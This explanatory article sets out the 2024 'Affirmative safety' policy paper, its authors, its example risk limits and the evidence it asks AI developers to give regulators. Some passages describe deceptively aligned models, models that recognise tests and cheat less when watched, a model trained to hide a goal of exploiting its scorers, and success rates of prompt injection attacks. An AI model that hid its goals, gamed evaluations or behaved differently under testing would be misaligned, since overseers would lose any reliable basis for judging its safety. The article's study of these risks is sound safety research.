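# The 2024 paper "Affirmative safety": its proposal, arguments and authors

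## The paper, its authors and where the idea came from

"Affirmative safety: An approach to risk management for high-risk AI" is a short policy paper from April 2024 by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger, Emily Dardaman, Simeon Campos and Evan Murphy. They argue that a company that builds or deploys a high-risk AI system should have to show a regulator that its activities keep certain dangers below set limits. It would not be enough that nobody has found the system dangerous. They call this principle affirmative safety and apply it only to advanced, high-risk systems. They also sketch the evidence a company could bring, including studies of a model's outputs and inner workings, signs of good security and a plan for emergencies.

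The authors submitted the paper on 14 April 2024 to arXiv, a server where researchers post work without waiting for peer review, although its catalogue number is from June 2024. The server holds only one version. In their opening sentence, the authors credit "prominent AI experts" with the earlier suggestion that companies should show that high-risk systems are safe before developing or deploying them. They wanted to work out what such a rule would require of a company.

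An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and evaluators often use one to look for danger. They can't have a model actually build a bioweapon, so they use substitute tasks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as answering more than half the questions in a set on bioweapon development, or opening an account on an online labor marketplace without help. Passing shows that a model has some of the ability in question, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt or further training might bring the ability out, and a more advanced model might underperform on purpose.

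The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears it. Suppose outside auditors test a new model for a month and are still unsure whether it is safe. The company may release the model if the auditors bear the burden, but not if the company does.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Clymer and colleagues note that six industries in the UK already use them. The setting matters because a developer who keeps a model on monitored servers has to make a different case from one who lets anybody download it.

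### Wasil's 2023 post on the burden of proof

Wasil had made the central argument a year earlier. On 25 April 2023 he posted *Shifting the burden of proof* to the online forum LessWrong. The same text appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023). He was responding to the view, which he had heard in conversation, that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, the testing team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, could find nothing wrong with it. Wasil thought this "a dangerous precedent to set". He wanted developers to supply evidence of safety for review by a government or government-approved body.

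He began by comparing two possible outcomes, the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity and the arrival of safe AI a few years or decades sooner. He argued that caution is the better policy because the potential loss is so much greater than the potential gain. He didn't estimate the probability of catastrophe, though the argument requires it to be more than negligible. The argument also assumes that delay does little harm, which people who expect AI to cure diseases would dispute.

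Wasil also doubted that the tests would detect dangerous abilities. He argued that nobody knew when these would emerge or whether the science of evaluation would advance fast enough to catch them, and that in many accounts of an AI takeover the model has reasons to hide its intentions. He conceded that progress might be gradual and failures easy to notice, and he did not think this view unreasonable, but he did not want to gamble on it. This is probably the strongest part of the post because it does not depend on any particular forecast. If tests can miss a danger, a clean result is weak evidence of safety, and a rule that treats it as permission to proceed relies on that weak evidence.

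His remaining reason was that developers have more money, more expertise and better access to their own models than outside auditors do, so they are better placed to produce the evidence. Wasil compared them with drug makers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to run trials, report the risks and wait for approval at each phase, rather than relying on auditors to discover whether a medicine is dangerous. But the company producing the evidence also profits from a favorable result, and government review is Wasil's only protection against that conflict of interest. He did not put the chance of an FDA-like regime for AI above 50%, but thought it worth pushing for.

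In the post, Wasil asked companies to "prove" that their models are safe, and in a footnote he mentioned research into what evidence would let someone claim "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a model is safe. He suggested that one possible criterion was understanding a model's decision-making fully or almost fully. Some readers replied that nobody could meet this standard. By 2024, he and his co-authors were instead asking for evidence that risk lies below a limit. Setting a limit means accepting that some risk will remain and deciding how much is acceptable, a question familiar to nuclear regulators. It also requires someone to estimate the risk.

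### From company promises to "affirmative safety"

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center published responsible scaling policies. A company that adopts one promises to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and to add safeguards as the dangers increase. Wasil (2023), in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, objected that governments should manage catastrophic risks, that the policies relied on tests that did not yet exist, and that competition would push companies to break them. A company that needs two years to bring its system under control will feel pressure to carry on regardless if a rival is two months behind. He pointed out that both organizations had written that a company could depart from its policy if it feared an irresponsible competitor. The remedies he listed included a licensing agency that could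 forbid a system until its maker had shown it was safe enough, though he considered a worldwide ban above a certain amount of computing power more robust.

The phrase "affirmative safety" was in use by October 2023. In *Taking control*, a report for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) complained that scaling policies presume a model safe until auditors show otherwise, the reverse of normal practice in high-risk industries. Andrea Miotti and Wasil were then at Control AI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. They wanted a single international consortium to have the exclusive right to do the most advanced research, and a global cap of 10^24 arithmetic operations on the computing power anyone else could use to train a model. Between a lower danger threshold and this cap, companies could proceed only if they gave affirmative evidence of safety.

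They gave examples of what that evidence might be. A company might show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. *Taking control* then admitted that "in practice, AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". The current version of the report, from September 2025, names Miotti as its only author.

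Wasil and his 2024 co-authors kept the demand for evidence and based their proposal on it, but dropped the consortium and the cap. They were also gentler with the companies. Wasil had sharply criticized Anthropic's scaling policy in the autumn, but in the 2024 paper he and his co-authors use it as a precedent, because Anthropic had promised not to develop more dangerous models until its security was good enough to protect them.

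### The safety-case paper of March 2024

Clymer and Krueger approached the subject from the engineering side. On 6 March 2024, less than six weeks before the affirmative safety paper, they published the safety-case report with Nick Gabrieli and Thomas Larsen. Researchers and legislators had been asking developers for evidence of safety without specifying what it should look like. A California bill, for example, called for a "positive safety determination". Clymer and colleagues set out to describe that evidence in detail.

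Under their procedure, a developer first describes everything it plans to deploy (models, surrounding software, human reviewers) and the setting. It then turns the general claim that nothing catastrophic will happen into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's server. After defending its assumptions about the setting, the developer divides the whole system into smaller ones. It argues that each has an acceptably low chance of causing one of those outcomes alone, and then that they are unlikely to do so in combination.

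They explain the arguments with an analogy about a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference). For AI, an inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument relies on the restrictions around the model. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do great harm but consistently behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers at least as credible as human experts.

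Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as models improved, because inability is the easiest to support but won't hold for more capable models. Developers can already run evaluations, and the argument is strong when a model's abilities fall far short of what would be dangerous. But a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet.

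The developer then has to rely more on the model's trustworthiness, which is much harder to establish. Rare inputs that never came up in testing may set off terrible behavior, and users may collectively search harder for weaknesses than the testers did. The developer also has to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it believes it is being watched. The authors thought this would probably require fundamental research advances. Deferring to AI advisers does not avoid the problem, because somebody must first establish that the advisers are trustworthy. The authors graded sixteen example arguments on practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, and none earned full marks on all three.

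The March report and the affirmative safety paper differ mainly in emphasis. Clymer and colleagues mention a risk limit, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and advise regulators to accept less risk where the harm would be worse, keep checking after deployment, and have outside experts write an opposing "risk case". But they are mainly concerned with how to build the argument that a system is safe. The April authors focus on who must make that argument and what limit the risk must stay under. They say the developer must make it and the regulator must choose the limit. They also want evidence about the developer's organization, including its safety culture.

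### The six authors

Wasil and Dardaman signed the paper as independent researchers. Wasil had come to AI policy from a doctoral program at the University of Pennsylvania, where he studied the use of technology in mental health care, according to *Akash Wasil*, a profile by TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. His next publications developed parts of the 2024 argument. "Affirmative safety" calls for companies to prepare for emergencies, and in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US government was prepared. They considered three scenarios: a model that escapes human control, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign actor, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

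In the loss-of-control scenario, the model behaves like a helpful assistant and can tell when it is being tested, and the evaluators do not believe they could detect a lie. The scenario turns a worry from Wasil's 2023 post into a story. Wasil and colleagues recommend remedies including regular government interviews with company staff, emergency drills, and auditors who work inside AI companies as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

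Wasil then turned to agreements between states. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), he and his co-authors suggested that a treaty could make reliable risk evaluations and mitigation a minimum safety standard. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) drew lessons for AI from past security agreements. In 2025 he joined the majority staff of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party to work on AI, semiconductors and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

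Clymer was at Columbia University. Before the safety-case report, he led a 2023 study of whether oversight of AI carries over to subjects where results are hard to measure, a problem similar to the one trustworthiness arguments face. Murphy was affiliated with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and with AI Governance & Safety Canada. He helped write the Berkeley center's 2023 guide to applying the US government's voluntary AI risk framework to general-purpose models, and later worked on a 2025 report about intolerable risks.

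Campos represented SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, and has stayed closest to the paper's theme. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies' safety frameworks lack the rigor of those in other high-risk industries, and set out a fuller procedure that begins with identifying the risks. They want each risk to have an owner, a named person responsible for it. They also treat evaluations as one of several warning indicators. Another could be the share of requests in which users have bypassed a model's safeguards.

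Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, has changed his position the most. With Bengio, Hinton and others, he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, and he helped establish the British government's institute for studying advanced AI. Since leaving the institute, he has dismissed many of the methods as "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. He is now a professor at the University of Montreal and runs Evitable, a nonprofit that he introduced in *AI is not inevitable* as "a bold bet that society will reject AI".

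In a January 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger put preventing extinction ahead of every other effort at resilience. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, reported that by September he was warning that slowing AI development would not be enough to avert disaster. This is a stricter position than the one he signed in 2024. Affirmative safety lets a company proceed once it has shown that the risk is low enough, whereas Krueger now wants governments to end the race to superintelligence. The two positions would have much the same effect as long as no company could produce the evidence.

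## The proposal: regulators set risk limits and developers show they meet them

In the 2024 paper, Wasil and colleagues propose that a regulator choose the dangers and set the limits, and that the developer provide evidence that it meets them. This division is sensible because how much danger the public should accept is a political question, which a company with a product to sell is badly placed to answer. The developer can more easily produce the evidence, as Wasil had argued in 2023.

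### From the choice of systems to the regulator's review

The rule would cover only "highly capable AI systems that present societal-scale risks". "Affirmative safety" uses this phrase for powerful general-purpose models, including "dual-use foundation models" as President Biden's executive order on AI defined them. These pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, for example because they make it much easier to design a biological weapon, mount a powerful cyberattack or evade human oversight. The paper offers no simpler test, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Somebody therefore has to judge a model dangerous enough to fall under the rule before its developer has to provide any evidence. If the regulator must establish that, part of the burden of proof returns to the regulator.

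For these systems, the regulator lists the kinds of harm it wants to prevent and sets a risk threshold for each, the highest probability of that harm it will accept. The paper's example is biological weapons. A regulator might set the limit at 1 in 100,000, and a developer would have to show that the way it builds and deploys its models keeps the risk below that figure.

A regulator would review the evidence about both the model and the company's practices, and decide whether the company was managing the risks well enough.

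The authors argue that other dangerous industries already work this way, and that the possible harm from AI is at least as great. They cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI is about 10–25%. That is 10,000 to 25,000 times the limit they suggest for losing control of AI, although his figure covers the whole industry and more kinds of disaster. If he is even roughly right, the leading developers are far from meeting the limit, and if he is far too pessimistic, they should be able to explain why.

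### The precedents

Wasil and colleagues write that US nuclear plants must keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1%. A footnote explains that this means 0.1% of certain other risks that people already face. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two such goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the combined risk from other accidents that Americans generally face. For cancer deaths in the surrounding population, the limit is 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first goal would let a plant add a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million.

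The NRC set these goals in a policy statement, not a regulation, so "must" is too strong a word for them. The statement did influence later regulatory decisions. The 1983 version, which "Affirmative safety" cites, began a two-year evaluation period, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Policy*. Still, the NRC did put a number on the extra risk that the public should bear. It also tied that number to dangers people already live with, whereas "Affirmative safety" doesn't tie its limits to anything comparable.

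The other nuclear figure in "Affirmative safety" is a closer match. The paper reports that reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Because this limit applies to one reactor over a stated time, anybody can work out what it means for a fleet. A hundred reactors exactly at the limit would have one such accident a century on average.

"Affirmative safety" draws on IEC 61508, an electronics standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for equipment on which safety depends. The standard has bands of likelihood, from "frequent" (more than 1 failure in 1,000 years) through "occasional" (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000) down to "incredible" (less than 1 in 10 million). It also has four levels of severity, from "negligible" (minor injuries) to "catastrophic" (several deaths). An engineer combines the two scales to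 put each hazard into one of four classes, set out in Johnson's *IEC 61508 Risk Classes*. A class I risk is intolerable under any circumstance. A class II risk is tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or grossly disproportionate in cost, and a class III risk is tolerable if reducing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. A class IV risk is negligible.

This precedent supports stating likelihood and severity together, but it does not supply a universal limit that a regulator could copy. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) labels the table of risk classes an "example" and presents its annexes as simplified illustrations, because the right method depends on the sector.

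"Affirmative safety" also borrows an argument from the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the seals in the booster rockets and eroded them without destroying the shuttle. Feynman called such damage "warnings that something is wrong". The designers had not expected it and nobody fully understood it, so the earlier safe flights did not guarantee that the next would be safe. This argument supports affirmative safety better than the numbers do. Developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do, so they can infer less from a record without catastrophe than an engineer could from the same record for a bridge.

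A reactor, though, has one purpose and a known setting. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that safety standards start from a system's intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model must also anticipate misuse, and the methods for doing that are immature. Most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems, and newer safety practices often fit badly with established risk management.

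### The eight example limits

Wasil and colleagues illustrate their scheme with eight categories of risk. They stress that the categories and numbers are only examples, and that the numbers do not rank the harms by priority.

| Risk | What would have to happen | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI-enabled weapons create a major global security risk | 1 in 100,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | AI-enabled attacks create a major national security risk | 1 in 100,000 |
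| Major national security threat | AI seriously threatens the country or the continuity of its government in some other way | 1 in 100,000 |
| Widespread loss of control | AI systems escape human control, with extinction or another catastrophe as a possible result | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bias and discrimination | Discrimination rises significantly and widely in hiring, policing or other important areas | 1 in 10,000 |
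| Misinformation | AI-enabled misinformation becomes a major threat to national security or democracy | 1 in 10,000 |
| Concentration of power | Power becomes concentrated to an unprecedented degree without adequate precautions | 1 in 1,000 |
| Economic shock | Automation causes an unexpected shock for which society has not prepared | 1 in 1,000 |

The limits add up to 0.224%, or about 1 in 450. If a developer met all of them, the chance of at least one of these harms would be at most that. Concentration of power and economic shock make up 0.2 percentage points of the total, or 89%, while the four harms with the strictest limits add only 0.004 points. The authors don't explain why the limits differ so much. An unprecedented concentration of power could be as hard to reverse as a loss of control over AI, yet its limit is 100 times higher.

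The total means little until a regulator decides what each limit applies to. "Affirmative safety" refers to what "an advanced AI developer must show", which suggests a limit per company, but it gives no period of time. Suppose that ten companies each release five models a year for ten years, and that every risk is independent and exactly at its limit. The total risk allowed would then vary greatly depending on whether each limit applies to a company for the whole decade, a company for one year or a single model.

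| What the limit applies to | Chance of widespread loss of control in the decade | Chance of at least one of the eight harms |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry, for the whole decade | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% |
| The whole industry, each year | about 1 in 10,000 | 2.2% |
| Each company, each year | about 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| Each model | about 1 in 200 | 67% |

The permitted risk of losing control differs by a factor of 500 between the first row and the last. If the limits applied to each model, society would probably suffer at least one of the eight harms within ten years even if every company complied. A regulator could avoid this by setting a total limit for the whole industry and dividing it among companies, as some governments do with pollution permits. Each company's allowance would then depend on how many rivals it had. Both approaches depend on someone being able to estimate such small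 probabilities.

### The comparison with NIST, and the missing machinery

The authors compare their approach with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's framework is voluntary, but the authors want binding rules. The framework also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, which regulators would decide under affirmative safety. The proposal is narrower, however, since NIST's framework covers many kinds of AI systems, including small and low-impact ones.

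Wasil and colleagues strongly agree with the recommendation in NIST's framework that, when severe harm is imminent or already happening, or catastrophic risks are present, a company should safely stop building and releasing the system until it can manage the risks well enough. A company following this advice stops once somebody has recognized an unacceptable risk, but under affirmative safety it needs evidence that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. Uncertainty is therefore a reason not to proceed.

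"Affirmative safety" leaves most of the regulatory process undesigned. It doesn't describe a licensing procedure or specify when, between the start of training and release, a company would have to submit its evidence. It proposes no penalties for ignoring the rule or misleading the regulator, and it doesn't estimate the cost of compliance or say who would pay for the reviews. These gaps are forgivable in a short paper about a principle, but the details could decide who bears the burden of proof. A company bears it if it must wait for approval, but if it may go ahead unless the regulator objects by a deadline, an understaffed regulator could let dangerous models through by running out of time.

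### Who bears the burden in 2026

The main laws and commitments of 2025 and 2026 mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk, without requiring them to show that the risk is below a limit set by a regulator.

Companies' safety frameworks generally rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, the Anthropic policy that the 2024 paper cites required stronger security once a model could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a large-scale biological attack. A company can test for an ability without estimating the probability of an attack, so capability thresholds are much easier to use than risk thresholds. But the public can't tell from them how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place.

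In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues recommend using both. A company would state the most risk it will accept, then use a model of how harm might occur to justify its choice of safeguards at each level of AI ability. They graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

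Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Campos co-wrote both this study and the 2024 paper, and the criteria follow his risk management framework, so the low marks partly reflect how far companies are from an ideal he helped define. The grades are also based on written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. The result on risk tolerance is less open to dispute because anyone can check whether a company has stated a measurable limit.

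In California, a 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies can verify their claims. Companies therefore have to supply evidence, as Wasil wanted, but they largely choose the standard they have to meet, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to promise little.

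The European Union comes closer to the 2024 proposal. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria, so a regulator receives the company's case and can judge it against those criteria.

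The White House's 2026 safety pact with AI companies is voluntary and relies largely on them to police themselves, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It therefore does not legally require companies to prove that a model is safe.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could block a model only after persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model would help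 somebody start a pandemic is 100 times the example limit in the 2024 paper, yet a court might not consider that risk imminent.

Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but the department would still have to make its own case. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the evaluators or the department. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. If nobody could tell whether a model was dangerous, the developer could release it, the outcome Wasil objected to in 2023.

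Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the criticism in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar for using that power must not be so high that the government never uses it. He promised to revise the wording on overriding state laws and offered to discuss the burden of proof further.

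Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that the evaluator, chosen by the developer, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The department would then have to prove its case with evidence that the developer largely controlled.

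## The technical and operational evidence the paper asks for

A limit such as 1 in 100,000 is useful only if a developer can produce relevant evidence. Wasil and colleagues divide technical evidence into behavioral (from a model's outputs), cognitive (from its internal workings) and developmental (from how its makers built it). They add operational evidence about the company itself. They offer the technical categories as a rough guide and admit that these overlap and leave things out.

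### Behavioral evidence

The authors suggest that regulators require evidence that a model acts as its developer intends and that its outputs stay safe. For example, a developer might show that the model will not help design certain biological weapons, whatever the prompt. The evidence is more convincing when the tests are more numerous, more varied and closer to real use. Red-teaming, in which the developer asks people to attack the model, strengthens the evidence further because attackers look for the worst inputs instead of the likely ones.

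Wasil and colleagues warn that current systems are highly vulnerable to such attacks, and that hardening a model against them may make it less robust in other ways. Models were still vulnerable in 2025. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rate was falling slowly, but attackers can easily try again after failing, so a developer could hardly base a claim of 1 in 100,000 on its model's refusals alone.

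The paper's main example is a less visible failure, in which a model trained partly on people's ratings of its answers can learn to give answers that merely look right to the rater. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice supplies the feedback and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or learned to please the novice. The novice stands in for humanity in a future where models know more than any expert. The usual measure, according to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), is how much worse the model serves people's aims under a novice's supervision than under an expert's. In a 2023 version, OpenAI researchers replaced the novice with a model the size of GPT-2 and tested whether it could train the far more capable GPT-4 to answer honestly.

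Wasil and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Anthropic researchers, in which people who could question a chatbot answered more accurately than either unaided people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The improvement may have come simply from participants relying on their own answers when they knew them and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't, which helps only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model can't.

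Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning a chatbot, but the chatbot alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the chatbot was wrong but didn't improve their overall accuracy. The experiment didn't involve training a model. It tested only the novices' judgment, which training on human feedback depends on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using methods of this kind in production.

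A further problem is that models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested, as Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results show how well models can recognize tests, but not whether they act on that recognition.

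The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found a large effect in one newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a setting that tempted the model to cheat, adding one line that identified the setting as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, an obvious test would reveal only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating.

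*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. Under affirmative safety, a company in that position would have to show in some other way that its model is safe.

### Cognitive evidence

Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators require empirical evidence that developers understand how their systems work. One test is whether a developer can predict what a model will do in situations that are new to it. If a model's outputs can mislead, a developer can study its internal activity with interpretability tools, but should also show that a deceptive model could not fool those tools.

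The authors propose a way to check this. Testers train two models that behave identically in a chosen set of situations, one that reliably follows its developer's instructions and one that is deceptively aligned. The developer sees the models' outputs only in those situations, so it has to examine their internal workings to tell them apart. In a harder version there are 100 models, and the developer doesn't know how many are deceptive. Testers would repeat the exercise in different settings and for different dangerous traits.

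The paper gives no results for such a test, but assumed numbers show what one could establish. Suppose that 10 of the 100 models are deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. On average:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Passed | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| All models | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the models that pass, 1 in 86.5 is still deceptive, or about 1.2%, down from 10% before the test. This result depends heavily on the starting share. If half of the models had been deceptive, about 9.5% of those that passed would be. A developer with one real model doesn't know the starting share. It also can't be sure of the detector's 90% success rate, because a detector that catches nine out of ten deceptive models in a test might have a true rate from about 55% to more than 99%. The testers also made these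 deceptive models on purpose, and deception that arises by accident in training may look different inside the model.

The 1.2% figure is also not a probability of catastrophe. A deceptive model might be unable to do great harm, or other safeguards might stop it, while an honest model might still help a user build a weapon. Someone would have to estimate these possibilities too before comparing the figure with a regulator's limit.

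"Affirmative safety" said in 2024 that research into models' internal mechanisms had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. That is no longer quite true, as a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic shows. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included interpretability and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. A regulator who wants cognitive evidence checked independently would therefore need to give the checkers much more than ordinary access to the model.

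Another experiment was close to the paper's example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An evaluator could use this method to expose behavior that a model hides from testers.

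Anthropic now uses interpretability in its published safety assessments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report that accompanies the model. For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. cheema objects that the system card includes little information about how, or how much, the model's behavior changed. Without that information, a regulator has reason to trust the behavioral tests less but can't determine by how much.

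Wasil and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require formal arguments about a model's internals. The developer would find a statement that would be evidence of safety if it were true, and then prove it. This is attractive because a computer can check a proof even when it is too complicated for people to understand. A proof that a model always reports what it believes would be especially valuable, since overseers could then ask it about its plans. The authors say that nobody knows how to guarantee this for powerful models, and that attempts to formalize a model's "beliefs" are at an extremely early stage. Researchers have had more success proving that small changes to an input will not change a model's output, which is a narrower property.

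AI has since become much better at mathematics, which could make the second step easier. OpenAI has had 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But mathematicians had already stated that problem precisely. Nobody has defined as precisely what it means for a model to be honest, and being better at proving things doesn't provide that definition.

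### Developmental evidence

"Developmental evidence" is anything a developer can show about how it designed and trained a model. Wasil and colleagues discuss only one form of it, an ambitious one, in which a system is safe by design because its makers have proved mathematically that it will stay within certain bounds. They say regulators could require such proofs for powerful systems. The proofs might concern the training process, the hardware or the code. One proposal is for software to carry a proof of its own safety, which a computer checks before running the software.

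The authors give a hypothetical example in which researchers discover a new way of building AI that comes with guarantees. Ideally it would be as cheap and effective as today's methods, but the authors think it would more likely take more time or money. Companies would then have little reason to adopt it voluntarily, so governments might have to forbid any other design above a certain level of ability.

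The paper points to Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose plan David Dalrymple set out in 2024. The program aims to describe a particular setting, such as an electricity grid, in mathematical terms, define what counts as safe, and have software verify that an AI system's actions will meet that standard. The guarantee depends on how accurate the description is. A grid is a reasonable place to start because it has physical laws and measurable limits, but nobody can write down everything that millions of people might do with a general-purpose chatbot's answers.

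Meanwhile, the largest developers are relying on less certain methods. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that, given the current state of research, it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring while it trains a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges as models become more capable.

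Records of ordinary training could also count as developmental evidence, though the paper doesn't discuss them. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave on particular prompts. They also cite evidence that removing harmful topics from the data helps prevent misuse of models that anyone can download. A developer could therefore show a regulator where its data came from and what it removed, which companies can do now, though this is far weaker evidence than a proof.

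### Operational evidence

Even a model that behaves well can become dangerous if someone steals its weights and runs it without the developer's safeguards. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer may need to show that it can protect the weights. Ideally, they write, government officials would set strict information security standards, check that companies meet them, and enforce them on everyone.

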